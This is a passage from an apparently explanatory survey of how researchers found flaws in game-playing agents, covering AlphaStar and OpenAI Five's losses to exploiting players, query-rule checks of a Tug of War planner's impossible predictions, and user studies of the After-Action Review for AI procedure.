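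AlphaStar did not always respond to signs of an early attack. In one game, AlphaStar, playing Protoss, scouted that its Zerg opponent had not built a second base and saw three enemy workers leave home. A good player would suspect an early attack from these signs. AlphaStar did nothing and lost to defensive buildings that the workers put up next to its base. In another game, the Terran agent's scouts found a hidden barracks, and the agent immediately built a bunker, held off the attack and won. Claims that AlphaStar ignored what its scouts saw are therefore too strong.

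AlphaStar also varied its strategy very little. The Zerg agent built a second base and then attacked with units called Ravagers in 28 of 30 games. The Protoss agent opened nearly every game with the same two raids on enemy workers. Liu attributes this to training the agents to find the best response to a mixture of opponents. A single fixed strategy can always be a best response to a fixed mixture, so this objective does not reward variety. Repetition also does little harm against anonymous opponents who haven't seen the earlier games. It would matter in a long series, but Vinyals and colleagues note that their test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated play. They stopped the test of Mid early because it was no longer anonymous after 50 games.

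Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional player, beat AlphaStar by exploiting a repeated reaction. In December 2018, a preliminary version had won all five games against him and all five against another professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch. That version was not restricted to a limited camera view and could act more often than the later agents. MaNa then played a prototype that did have to move a camera. He kept threatening its base with a few soldiers in a warp prism, a flying transport, and AlphaStar kept turning its army back to deal with them. This gave him time to build the army that won the game. The later Final Zerg agent showed the same weakness. Liu describes two opponents who kept its army busy for a long time with a transport and a couple of units, and both won.

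The developers tested the league against 17 strategies that it had not trained on, including the "cannon rush", in which a Protoss player secretly builds cannons next to the enemy base. The main agents' results against them improved during training, but AlphaStar still lost to five of the seven cannon rushes mentioned in Liu's game summaries. One opponent won by building a cannon in a narrow gap behind other buildings, where AlphaStar's workers could not attack it together. Stronger opponents may partly explain this poor record, since four of the five losses were to Grandmasters and both wins were against Masters.

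### Precise control as an explanation for the wins

Liu argues that AlphaStar won mostly through precise control of its units. Vinyals and colleagues had limited how often it could act, but people waste many of their actions. At one moment, a human opponent was taking 461 actions a minute and AlphaStar 221, but only 48 of the human's actions had any effect, while all of AlphaStar's did. People also use about half of their actions to move the camera, while AlphaStar uses about a third.

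Liu therefore estimated how many effective actions the Protoss agent and its opponents made, excluding camera actions. The averages in Liu's tables allow the same estimate for the other factions.

| Faction | AlphaStar's effective non-camera actions per minute | Opponents' | AlphaStar's advantage | Share of games won against Grandmasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 124 | 78 | 58% | 79% |
| Zerg | 127 | 89 | 42% | 54% |
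| Terran | 112 | 95 | 18% | 33% |

The agents with a larger advantage in control did better against Grandmasters. This fits Liu's explanation, but three agents are too few to establish it.

Precise control can also make a risky decision correct. When Zerglings (small, fast attackers) entered AlphaStar's base, a human player in its position should have moved the workers to safety. AlphaStar instead fought back with the workers, pulled each injured one out in time, and lost none. An observer using human standards would have wrongly recorded this choice as an error.

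Some evidence suggests that control doesn't fully explain AlphaStar's wins. Vinyals and colleagues limited it to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, and its reactions were delayed. TLO, who co-wrote the paper, found its control excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. In a smaller experiment, agents trained with a looser action limit became weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest those agents may have spent too much of their training on the details of fighting. However, limiting the number of actions doesn't make each action less accurate, and Liu thinks a fair test should include some human-like mistakes in selecting and aiming.

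Later in 2019, a newer version of AlphaStar beat Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, by four games to one. It played Protoss in three of the games and lost the only one it played as Terran. Several critics had expected AlphaStar to keep losing to the very best players. They overestimated how much its errors would hurt it, but it still made them. In its Protoss games, it left gaps between its buildings through which Serral's units could reach its workers, and it sometimes built the wrong units to fight his army. It made up for this with fast production and excellent control in battle. Five games is also a small sample, and an evenly matched agent would win at least four of five 19 percent of the time. Another strong player at the same event reportedly won seven of ten games against AlphaStar, and by the end he seemed to have worked out how to beat it.

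Other groups built StarCraft II agents after AlphaStar. Liu reports that one called SCC beat professional players in June 2020, with more effective actions per minute than AlphaStar and apparently without a camera limit. TStarBot-X, whose developers published its code, was weaker and relied partly on hand-written rules. Since 2024, researchers have also tested language models in the game.

### The dispute over causal reasoning

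A player planning an attack might think, "If I do this, my opponent can do that, so I should do something else." Critics argued that AlphaStar never reasons this way. League training can lead to the same decision without this reasoning, because an agent that makes the bad attack loses to agents with the right reply, and training gradually changes its behaviour. An agent trained this way would have good replies only to the strategies it met in training. It would also be bad at laying out a base, since the position of one building rarely matters but the whole layout can decide a battle. AlphaStar had both weaknesses, and the critics took them as signs that it had no causal reasoning.

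However, an agent that does work out consequences can have the same weaknesses, which undermines this argument. Lam and colleagues' agent explicitly searches through actions and replies, but it predicted that damaged bases would regain health. If an agent has learned to make false predictions about unfamiliar situations, reasoning from those predictions won't prevent mistakes.

AlphaStar's design doesn't settle the question either. It is a reactive agent that builds no search tree, but its network may still work out consequences internally. Defenders of this view pointed to AlphaGo Zero, one of DeepMind's Go programs, whose policy network plays at a professional level without search, even in positions it never met in training. Critics replied that AlphaGo Zero had learned from the results of searches, while AlphaStar had not. This difference weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that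 AlphaStar's network failed to work out consequences.

Good moves are also ambiguous. The agent that found the hidden barracks may have predicted an attack, or it may only have learned that a bunker usually follows such a discovery. A better test would be a situation in which habit and consequences favour different actions. The closest example is the agent that kept ordering a base at a normal site, although creep made building there impossible. It failed to act on the consequences there, but it may have done so in other situations.

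### OpenAI Five's public games

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero", and a team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that copies of one network controlled all five heroes. The game was limited to 17 of its 117 heroes, and some items were removed. In April 2019, the agent beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Dotabuff (2019), a site that covers the game, credited the win mostly to correct split-second decisions, such as which enemy to attack and when to use a spell.

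A short match against champions leaves little time to find a weakness. OpenAI already knew that players could beat its earlier one-on-one bot with clever strategies. At an event where players tried to beat that bot by any means, they could confuse it by luring dozens of creeps into chasing them. OpenAI therefore opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days, in an experiment called Arena, to see whether anyone could find a similar strategy. Irpan (2019), a machine-learning researcher, predicted beforehand that someone would find a trick that OpenAI Five handled badly.

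OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. Berner and colleagues counted abandoned games as wins, and these made up 3,140 of the 7,215 wins. Most of the teams that quit probably did so because they were losing, but some quit before the main game had begun. Without the abandoned games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0 percent.

The 42 losses were very unevenly distributed. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the agent played 459 games before a human team beat it. Twenty-nine teams eventually did, and one of them won ten games in a row. The other 28 teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won only once, although GamesBeat also reports a few streaks of two or three wins. A team equal to OpenAI Five would win ten given games in a row about once in a thousand tries, so the team with ten wins had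 almost certainly found a weakness.

According to ONE Esports, the team won by spreading out along the map's three main paths and avoiding large fights, in which OpenAI Five was very strong. They intercepted its creeps before they reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby. They also used invisibility to attack buildings and escape. Once they had exposed the Ancient, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and OpenAI Five was too slow to defend it.

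Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said after Arena that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. This is fair, since thousands of teams tried and only a handful won more than once. But one skilled team found a method within four days that worked ten times in a row, and that team's games barely affected the overall win rate. Later researchers trained programs to look for such methods instead of relying on volunteers.

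### Finding the cause of an odd move

Some of OpenAI Five's odd moves may have had good reasons. Its heroes sometimes placed four "wards", items that reveal part of the map, on the same spot when one would have been enough. When a player asked about this in a Reddit discussion started by nadipity, a member of the OpenAI team, another team member suggested that the heroes were getting rid of wards to free space for other items. A script that OpenAI's programmers wrote to control which items a hero kept in reserve may have contributed to the behaviour.

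Other hand-written scripts decided what the heroes bought and how they used the courier that delivers their items. A viewer who saw a hero without a useful item could easily have blamed the neural network for a programmer's choice. Brockman called the scripted parts a clear weakness that more training would not fix, but thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility.

Dotabuff gives an example of a move that looked bad but worked well. OpenAI Five often paid to revive a dead hero immediately, even when it then used the hero only to collect resources. Human players usually do this out of frustration. The agent's heroes had similar amounts of money, so no single payment cost it much, and reviving them quickly helped it keep its lead in experience.

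Even when a move is clearly wrong and comes from the network, a recording doesn't show whether the agent misjudged the position or predicted it incorrectly. The agent may also have been unlucky, because AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both sample their actions from the policy's probabilities. Bad luck could explain a single order to build on creep, but it is an unlikely explanation for an error that repeats, such as five minutes of these orders.

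An observer can also estimate how often an error occurs from a complete set of games, but not from a collection of striking clips. Liu's 90 games are enough to find common habits, but an error that appears in none of them could still plausibly occur in 3 percent of similar games. If a false prediction never changes an action, as with the 900-point base in the invented game, no number of recordings will reveal it.

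## Inspection of search trees in a real-time strategy game

A search tree contains all the futures that an agent considered, including those that never happened, so it can reveal false predictions even when they don't change the agent's actions. Researchers at Oregon State University inspected such trees in two studies of an agent they had trained to play Tug of War, a small strategy game. The agent won most of its games, but its trees contained thousands of predictions that were impossible under the game's rules. The studies provide much weaker evidence that these errors ever made the agent lose a game.

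### Tug of War

Lam and colleagues built the game with StarCraft II's engine. The map has two lanes, top and bottom, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Before each 30-second wave, a player chooses one lane and buys buildings there. Every building produces one soldier at the start of each wave. The soldiers walk towards the enemy base automatically and fight whatever they meet in their lane. Of the three soldier types, Marines beat Immortals, Immortals beat Banelings, and Banelings beat Marines.

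Each base starts with 2,000 points of health and cannot regain any it loses. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all four bases survive 40 waves, or 20 minutes, the player with the weakest base loses.

Players can also save up for pylons, expensive buildings that raise their income for the rest of the game. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) explain in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* that a player who saves for a pylon buys fewer soldiers in the meantime and may be open to attack, while the opponent can only guess what the savings are for. Unspent money is the only hidden information in the game, and a player could in principle work out the amount from the opponent's past purchases.

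Players can't control soldiers once they are on the map, so an agent has to win by choosing what to buy and where. This rules out precise unit control, which may explain many of AlphaStar's wins. An agent makes at most 40 decisions in a game, few enough for a person to look at the search behind each one.

### The agent

Before each wave, the agent receives a summary of the game that includes the wave number, the health of all four bases, the agent's money, both players' buildings, and the number of soldiers of each type in each quarter of each lane. The summary leaves out the soldiers' exact positions and individual health. The search tree consists of summaries in the same format.

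The team first trained reactive agents by self-play against a growing pool of earlier agents. Each agent learned a *Q-function*, a network that estimates the chance of winning after a given action in a given state. The network estimates the probability of each way the game might end, such as the destruction of the enemy's top base, and the agent's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of the endings in which it wins.

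The planning-based agent uses the best of these Q-functions as an *action ranker*, to select which purchases the search considers. The same Q-function also serves as the value function, giving each state the value of the best action available there. One error in the network could therefore both exclude a good purchase from the search and assign wrong values to the states that follow from the others.

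The transition model is a separate network trained on games that involved the pool's agents and random agents, and on the stored experience of the final self-play agent. Given a state and both players' purchases, it predicts a single state 30 seconds later, although the outcomes of fights depend partly on luck.

At each decision point, the ranker picks 20 purchases for the agent and 10 for the opponent. The transition model predicts the state that results from each of the 200 combinations. From each state, the search expands 5 further purchases for the agent and 3 for the opponent, which leads to 3,000 states one minute ahead. The value function scores those states, and the agent uses minimax to choose among the 20 original purchases.

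Self-play training took two days. Lam and colleagues thought the resulting agent was probably better than most people with some experience of the game, but they report no matches against people. The agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against agents that don't search. Some of those opponents may have been much weaker, but the win rate suggests that the search helped overall despite its false predictions.

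### Thirteen lost games

For the 2021 study, three of the system's main developers and two designers of the agent spent about four hours over several sessions looking for flaws together. They examined defeats because they expected reasoning errors to have contributed to them. The agent had to play many games against the pool before it lost 13.

Lam and colleagues soon stopped inspecting the early decision points. Nearly every purchase at those points had about the same estimated chance of winning, since a strong agent can recover from a poor start. They turned to decision points just before a sudden drop in the estimate, and to those where the estimates varied a lot between purchases. At each one, their interface first displayed the line of play that the search rated best for both sides, and they could open other branches from there.

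One tree contained a kind of error that the later study found thousands of times. At decision point 39, the model predicted that the agent's bottom base would have almost no health left, but at decision point 40 on the same branch, it predicted that the base would have more health.

In another game, the model predicted two enemy Immortals in the bottom lane, although the opponent had no building that could produce them. The agent owned an Immortal building in that lane. The team suspected the model had seen too few Immortals there to learn how soldiers depend on buildings.

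In a third error, the model let purchases in one lane affect its prediction for the other. If both players buy only in the top lane, their purchases can't change what happens in the bottom lane during that wave. But the model predicted different numbers of Marines in the bottom lane for two different combinations of top-lane purchases. The model's predictions contain no randomness, so luck in combat doesn't explain the difference.

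The error most likely to affect a choice was that play continued after a defeat. On one branch, the model predicted that the agent's bottom base would have about zero health at decision point 26, which would end the game. The model still predicted a state for decision point 27, the value function estimated some chance of winning from it, and minimax carried that estimate back to the start of the tree. A line of play that led to certain defeat could therefore rank above a better one. Lam and colleagues add that this could equally be a fault in the search procedure, which should have treated a health of nearly zero as zero and stopped. A programmer could fix that without retraining.

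The last example is less convincing. Two almost identical branches led to almost identical states, but the agent was likely to win by destroying the enemy's top base on one branch and the bottom base on the other. This goes against common sense, but the agent's choice depends on its total chance of winning, which may have been about the same on both branches.

Most of these flaws had simple descriptions, so the team could search for more of them automatically. They wrote a script that checked every tree from six lost games for bases that gained health. In four of those games, it found the error at the decision point just before defeat. Some of the predicted gains were larger than 10 percent, enough to mislead the agent in a close game.

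Four out of six lost games is a small sample, compatible with a true rate from about 22 to 96 percent. The result also needs a comparison with games the agent won, because one tree holds about 3,200 predictions and even a rare error will turn up in most trees. If one prediction in 1,000 broke the rule, independently of the others, 96 percent of trees would contain at least one violation.

### Why a winning agent may misjudge losing positions

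Lam and colleagues attribute the health error to the agent's success. Late in training the agent won most of its games, so its bases were rarely close to destruction, and the transition model had few examples of such states to learn from.

Suppose an agent plays 1,000 games of 30 decisions each and wins 90 percent of them. If its base is nearly destroyed only at the last two decisions of each lost game, those states make up 200 of 30,000 examples, or 0.7 percent. Training reduces the average error over all the examples, and correct predictions for these states lower that average only slightly, even though they might save a game. As the agent improves, these states become rarer still.

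This account is plausible and would explain how a high win rate can help cause the errors it hides, but the studies don't test it. One could test it by training a second transition model on extra games in which the agent is losing, then comparing the two models' errors. Lam and colleagues recommend more training of this kind but don't report retraining an agent.

### Query rules

The 2022 study replaced the single script with a general method called C4RL, short for "CheckList for reinforcement learning". CheckList is a method for testing language software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed it because the usual measure, accuracy on unseen text, often overestimates how well the software works. Testers write templates that generate many sentences, along with the answers the software should give.

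CheckList has three types of test, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). A minimum functionality test uses simple examples to check one ability. An invariance test makes a change to the input that should not affect the answer, and a directional expectation test makes one that should change the answer predictably. For example, if a program rates a sentence as positive, negating the sentence should make the rating negative. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, a team responsible for a commercial product found new bugs in a model that had already been tested extensively.

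Lam and colleagues applied the same idea to the steps inside a search. Their query rules come in three classes.

| Class | What the rule compares | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Static state rule | Quantities within one state | The agent has Immortals but no building that produces them |
| Transition rule | A state and the one predicted to follow it | A base gains health |
| Symmetry rule | A prediction and the prediction for a mirrored state | The lanes change places, but the predicted Marines don't |

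A tester can apply these rules without knowing what would really have happened, which is useful because only one branch of each tree is ever played out. In a game with 29 decisions, a tester could compare at most 29 of the agent's tens of thousands of one-wave predictions with the actual result.

Symmetry rules take the most computation because they need predictions that the agent never made during the game. The software swaps the two lanes, or the two players, in every stored state and action and runs the network again on the altered versions. If the results are not mirror images, at least one prediction must be wrong, though the rule can't show which. This catches some errors in the value function, because swapping the lanes should not change the chance of winning. Researchers have since run similar consistency checks on chess programs.

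A query rule can only find predictions that are impossible or suspicious, and many false predictions are neither, so an agent could pass every rule and still predict badly. For example, if a base's health will fall from 950 to 700, a prediction of 900 is false but breaks no rule about health.

### One rule as a database query

C4RL stores the search trees in a database. One table lists the games and whether the agent won each of them. Others hold the states, the purchases that connect them, and the estimated chances of winning. A transition rule joins each state to the purchases made there and to the state predicted to follow, and then keeps the cases that match a condition:

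$$\sigma_{\text{rule}}\,(\text{States}\bowtie\text{Actions}\bowtie\text{States})$$

The symbol ⋈ stands for joining tables, and σ for selecting the rows that satisfy the rule. For the health of the enemy's top base, the condition is that the later value exceeds the earlier one by more than 5 points. With slightly simplified column names, the full query might look like this:

```sql
SELECT before.decisionIdx, COUNT(*)
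FROM States AS before
JOIN Actions AS purchase ON purchase.parentStateId = before.id
JOIN States AS after ON after.parentActionId = purchase.id
WHERE after.enemyHealthTop - before.enemyHealthTop > 5.0
GROUP BY before.decisionIdx;
```

The query counts the violations at each decision point. It ignores a base that falls from 1,200 points to 1,150, a difference of −50, but counts a rise from 400 to 640 as a violation. Users type only the condition, and C4RL generates the rest of the query. It then shows a bar chart of the violations, and users can open any tree to see the violating states in yellow.

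Without the tolerance of 5 points, the rule can flag errors that seem too small to affect a purchase. In the example that Lam and colleagues use to present the interface, the rule has no tolerance and flags a base for an impossible increase from 1,991 points to 1,994.

### The developers' test

Some of the agent's developers then tried C4RL on one game the agent had lost. The game had 29 decision points, and the search trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions.

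| Impossible prediction | Violations | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's top base gains more than 5 points | 26,540 | All but the first two decision points, or nearly all of the rest |
| The agent's top base gains health | 2,403 | Five decision points |
| The agent has Immortals without a building for them | 663 | Three decision points, with 611 at the last one |
| The agent has Banelings without a building for them | 2 | Decision point 2 |
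| An enemy base loses health although the agent has no buildings to attack it with | 6,311 | The first five decision points |

The enemy's top base gained health in about 26 percent of the predicted transitions, and the agent's own top base did so in 2.3 percent. The total number of transitions is a little uncertain, because Lam and colleagues also give a maximum of 1,227 per tree, and 29 trees of that size would hold only 35,583. They use the larger total, which fits the size of search they describe.

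The contrast between Immortals and Banelings supports the idea that the model makes mistakes about things it has rarely seen. Banelings are cheaper, the agent bought them more often, and the model almost never added nonexistent ones. The developers also noticed that gains in health were most frequent in states where the agent's own base was weak, which is expected given the shortage of losing positions.

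The largest count is harder to explain this way because it concerns the enemy's base, and an agent that usually wins must have seen enemy bases lose health in almost every game. These violations also began at the third decision point, when the agent was probably not yet close to losing.

A simpler explanation is that much of this count comes from ordinary imprecision. When nobody attacks a base, its correct future health equals its present health, so any overestimate is an impossible gain. If the model's errors in such cases were normally distributed around the correct value, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points (0.4 percent of full health), about 26 percent of those predictions would break the 5-point rule. The actual gains may have been larger, and the earlier script had found some above 10 percent. But gains of 6 and 600 points each add one to the count, and Lam and colleagues don't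 report how large the gains in this game were.

The rule about lost health, as printed, has no tolerance, so a predicted fall from 2,000 points to 1,999 would count among the 6,311 violations.

A single bias could account for most of the 26,540 violations, because one network made all of the predictions, many of them from nearly identical states.

### Whether the errors caused the defeat

The developers wanted to learn how reasoning flaws had contributed to this defeat, but they can't tell from their counts because they examined only a lost game. The won games might have had just as many violations. They could easily have checked, since the database already recorded which games the agent had won.

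The timing of the errors suggests that many of them had little effect on the result. Of the 663 states with impossible Immortals, 611 belonged to the last decision point, when the game was probably already lost. All the phantom damage to the enemy occurred in the first five decisions, when even bad choices did little harm, according to the 2021 study. The gains in the enemy's health ran through most of the game, so they are more likely to have mattered. But if the model overestimated that health by about the same amount after every purchase, the ranking of the purchases may not have changed.

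A defeat can also have causes outside the learned components, although Lam and colleagues attribute all inferior play to those components. Both players buy at the same time, but minimax models the opponent as choosing after seeing the agent's purchase. In a game built on a rock-paper-scissors relationship, an agent that always makes the same purchase in the same situation can lose to an opponent who anticipates it, however accurate the agent's predictions are. An agent can also lose because fights involve luck.

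A tester could find out whether an error mattered by correcting the impossible predictions, rerunning the search and checking whether the agent's purchase changes. If it does, the tester could play out the game from that point many times with each purchase. Neither study includes such an experiment.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) uses a related procedure for planners in simulated control tasks. The procedure restores the simulator to exactly the same state several times, carries out a different sequence of actions each time, and compares the actual results with the predicted ones. On this view, a planner needs to compare its options correctly. In Tug of War, the procedure would show whether false health predictions had caused the agent to rank its purchases incorrectly.

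The most controlled evidence on which errors matter comes from a much simpler game. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) used a grid of 64 squares on which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and six are distractions, such as a color and the position of an irrelevant object. The paper tested the same planner with many transition models and controlled how much error each model made on each kind of number.

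They measured the error that matters like this:

$$\text{DRPE}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

Here *ŝ* is the predicted state, *s* is the true state, and *H* is the number of steps ahead. The weight *w*ⱼ reflects how much the position's value depends on the number *j*, and is zero for the distractions. If every number has the same weight, the formula gives the total error.

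Two of the models had total errors within 1 percent of each other, but the planner reached the goal in 97 percent of attempts with one and 37 percent with the other, whose errors were mostly in important numbers. Across 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for weighted error. Small errors did no harm, even in important numbers, because the planner rounded positions to the nearest square. Success stayed level until the errors were large enough to put the agent or the key on the wrong square, then fell sharply.

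Base health matters in Tug of War because it decides who wins. By analogy, though, a false gain of 6 points could be harmless while one of 600 is not, so the size of violations may be more informative than their number. The formula would be difficult to apply to Tug of War. Wang and colleagues could calculate the weights exactly because their game has only 16,384 relevant states. They also tried to estimate the weights from a learned model, as a tester of a larger game would have to, but failed.

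### Later work

Seven graduate students also tried C4RL in the 2022 study, but no published work seems to apply its query rules to another game-playing agent. The underlying idea also appears in *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey of learned transition models. It lists "constraint consistency" as one condition for such a model, meaning that the model's predicted futures should obey the laws of whatever it models. The survey warns that single-step measurements often miss violations, which can still be catastrophic for planning.

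The closest later work in StarCraft II is StarWM, a transition model introduced in *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). StarWM is a language model trained to predict, in text, what a player will see five seconds after a given action. A second language model proposes an action, reads the prediction and keeps or changes its choice. In one example, the second model planned to build a supply depot, which raises the limit on army size. StarWM predicted that this would leave very little money while the player still had plenty of room for new units, so the second model trained a worker instead.

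Zhang and colleagues scored StarWM's predictions separately from the win rate, which is rare for StarCraft II agents. They compared StarWM with a baseline that predicts no change. StarWM's error for the player's minerals was 0.19 on their scale, against 0.49 for the baseline. Its error for the positions of enemy units was slightly higher than the baseline's, 18.1 against 16.1, because the fog of war hides most of what the enemy is doing.

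The agent still won more games with StarWM. With the larger of two language models making the choices, it won 28 of 60 games against the game's built-in opponents, compared with 13 of 60 without StarWM. It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the accuracy of the predictions. In a test with the smaller model against the strongest built-in opponent, the agent won none of 20 games when it acted immediately, one when it only reconsidered its choice, two with predictions from an untrained model, and four with StarWM.

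These scores measure average error, so an impossible prediction counts like any other inaccurate one. However, StarWM's predictions are readable, and a tester could apply query rules to them, such as one that flags a building under construction that becomes less complete.

Another method starts from the agent's actions, so it also works on reactive agents. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) extracts simple rules for when a trained policy chooses or avoids an action, then extends those rules to situations that a person has marked as equivalent. It forces the policy to follow the extended rules during play and checks which of them improve the results. An improvement is evidence that the original inconsistency was reducing the agent's reward, and the Tug of War studies have no such evidence.

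In robotics, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) includes the repair and the second test that the Tug of War studies lack. A simulated robot arm had to move a cube. When the arm's grasp missed, the transition model sometimes predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway, and the planner chose actions that relied on this prediction. A better search couldn't have fixed the problem, because the prediction it used was false. The researchers let the planner act, collected its failures, retrained the transition model on them, and then retrained the planner.

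Success on the harder tasks rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with one transition model and from 66.6 to 84.8 percent with another. The false grasps became much rarer in the first model. These results are fairly good evidence that the false grasps had been causing failures, though the extra training may have improved other predictions too. They also support the remedy Lam and colleagues proposed, which was more training on the situations where the agent fails.

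Query rules don't work on planners with unreadable states, such as MuZero. For these planners, *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) offers a partial substitute. It found that a longer search could make them worse, because the search sometimes ended in a plan that looked good only because of the model's errors. For one standard search method, this happened on up to half of the problems it had previously solved.

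The remedy is a second network that estimates which actions would lead from one predicted state to the next. If its estimate doesn't match the actions in the plan, the planner lowers the plan's score. This improved planning with three existing models and added at most 3.1 percent to the planning time. But the check only compares a plan with its own predicted states, not with the game's rules. A prediction in which a damaged base regained health could pass, as long as the predicted states still matched the planned purchases.

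## Studies of people looking for an agent's faults

Most of the people who found impossible predictions in the Tug of War agent's search trees had built the agent or its interface, so they knew a lot about where to look. The same group at Oregon State University also asked people who had never seen the agent to look for its faults. A fixed review procedure roughly tripled the number of errors these reviewers found, but they still found less than a quarter of the errors on their screens.

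### After-Action Review for AI

The U.S. Army devised the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s as a debriefing after training exercises. A leader asks the soldiers what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and what they should do differently. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) adapted it for people who know a game well but little about AI and have to decide when to rely on an agent.

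| Step | What happens in a review of the Tug of War agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the rules | A facilitator explains the game and how the review will work |
| 2. Explain the objective | The facilitator explains what the agent is trying to achieve |
| 3. Review what was supposed to happen | The reviewer predicts what should happen in the next rounds |
| 4. Identify what happened | The reviewer watches those rounds and describes them |
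| 5. Examine why | The reviewer suggests a reason, notes anything good, bad or interesting, and then sees part of the search tree |
| 6. Formalize learning | The reviewer says what the agent should change, and whether they would let it make such decisions for them |
| 7. Formalize learning overall | The reviewer sums up what went well, what didn't and what to do differently |

Steps 3 to 6 repeat for each decision under review. Reviewers predict the agent's move before they see it, so they can't easily convince themselves afterwards that they expected it.

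Dodge and colleagues first tried the procedure on 11 students who knew real-time strategy games but had taken no AI classes. Only one said it didn't help, and many of the others said it kept their thinking organized. But several students were sure they could see a long-term plan in the search tree, such as destroying the enemy's bottom base. The agent looks only two rounds ahead, so the tree could not have contained one.

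A second study tested what reviewers gain from seeing the agent's predictions. Twenty-two students reviewed seven decisions from a game the agent won. One group saw only the purchases the agent had considered and its estimated chance of winning with each. The other group could also open the predicted futures behind those estimates.

The group without the futures reported a flaw or confusion in only four comments, each time questioning the agent's strategy. In three of them, participants asked why the agent had left money unspent at decision point 36. It won at decision point 37, so saving the money probably did it no harm. The group with the futures made nine such comments, some of which pointed out false predictions. One student, for example, noticed that the agent had predicted the wrong number of Marines. Dodge and colleagues see being able to prove a prediction false as a key strength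 of showing the tree.

Many reviewers don't explore a tree even when they can. Of the 21 students whose screen recordings survived, 10 only moved the diagram around or zoomed in. All 10 would have missed any error on a branch that the interface hides at first.

### How many faults reviewers find

These two studies were too small and informal to measure how much the procedure helps. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran a controlled experiment with 65 people. All had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours, and none had taken a class in AI. A coin flip determined whether each person reviewed the agent with or without AAR/AI.

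Both groups had a 30- to 40-minute tutorial, watched the same game, and looked for problems in the same parts of the search trees at decision points 8 and 15. Both predicted the agent's next purchase and described what it did. The AAR/AI group also had to say why things had happened and what they would change. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and they could label each problem.

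The trees contained ten known errors, five at each decision point. Khanna and colleagues classified half as errors of the transition model and half as errors of the value function. All were based on mistakes the agent had made, but people in trial runs rarely noticed some of these, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. In one predicted state, for example, the agent had 21 Marines in a lane where it should have had no more than four.

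Participants earned one point for marking where an error was and another for describing it, or half a point if the description was only partly correct. *Recall* is the share of the 20 available points that a participant earned. *Precision* is the participant's points divided by twice the number of problems they reported.

| Average per participant | With AAR/AI (33 people) | Without AAR/AI (32 people) |
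|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The AAR/AI group earned credit equivalent to finding 2.3 of the ten errors, compared with 0.8 for the other group. This difference is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in precision is less certain, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

Khanna and colleagues also write that the AAR/AI group was almost six times as likely to find any given error. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if readers take it as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 50 percent of one group and 15 percent of the other found an error, the odds ratio would be 5.7, but people in the first group would be only 3.3 times as likely to find it.

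The share of reports that were false alarms was probably lower than the more than 80 percent that the precision figures suggest. A reviewer who correctly reported one error in three places would get credit for it only once and have a precision of 33 percent, despite raising no false alarms. A report of a real error that was not among the chosen ten would get no credit. The AAR/AI group also used 70 labels, in about 435 reports, to say that something was not a problem after all. The paper doesn't include a count of the reports that were wrong.

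Reviewers in practice would probably find a smaller share of an agent's errors than the participants did, because the participants knew that the agent was going to lose, most of the errors were larger than in reality, and the researchers had cut the trees down to parts that contained them. Only one error, a prediction with one Marine too few, appeared at its natural size. According to the paper, nobody in the group without AAR/AI found it, but the errors are numbered somewhat inconsistently, so it is slightly uncertain whether this is the error they missed. However, the participants had limited time, and the researchers deliberately never told them what counted as a problem.

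The experiment doesn't show which part of AAR/AI helped. The AAR/AI group spent significantly more time on both decisions, which may explain some of the improvement. Labels may also have helped. Participants with more labels about the game, counting or how AI works tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.54. One participant who used the label "number" had counted nine Marines in total but only six on the map. But people who understood the errors better would also have written better labels, so the labels may not have caused the higher scores.

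Using several reviewers would help with the low recall. Between them, the people in the AAR/AI group found all ten errors. If each reviewer independently had a 23 percent chance of finding a given error, at least one of ten reviewers would find it 93 percent of the time. The figure would be lower for errors that are hard for everyone to see, and someone would have to sort through about 130 reports.

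### Choosing which decisions to review

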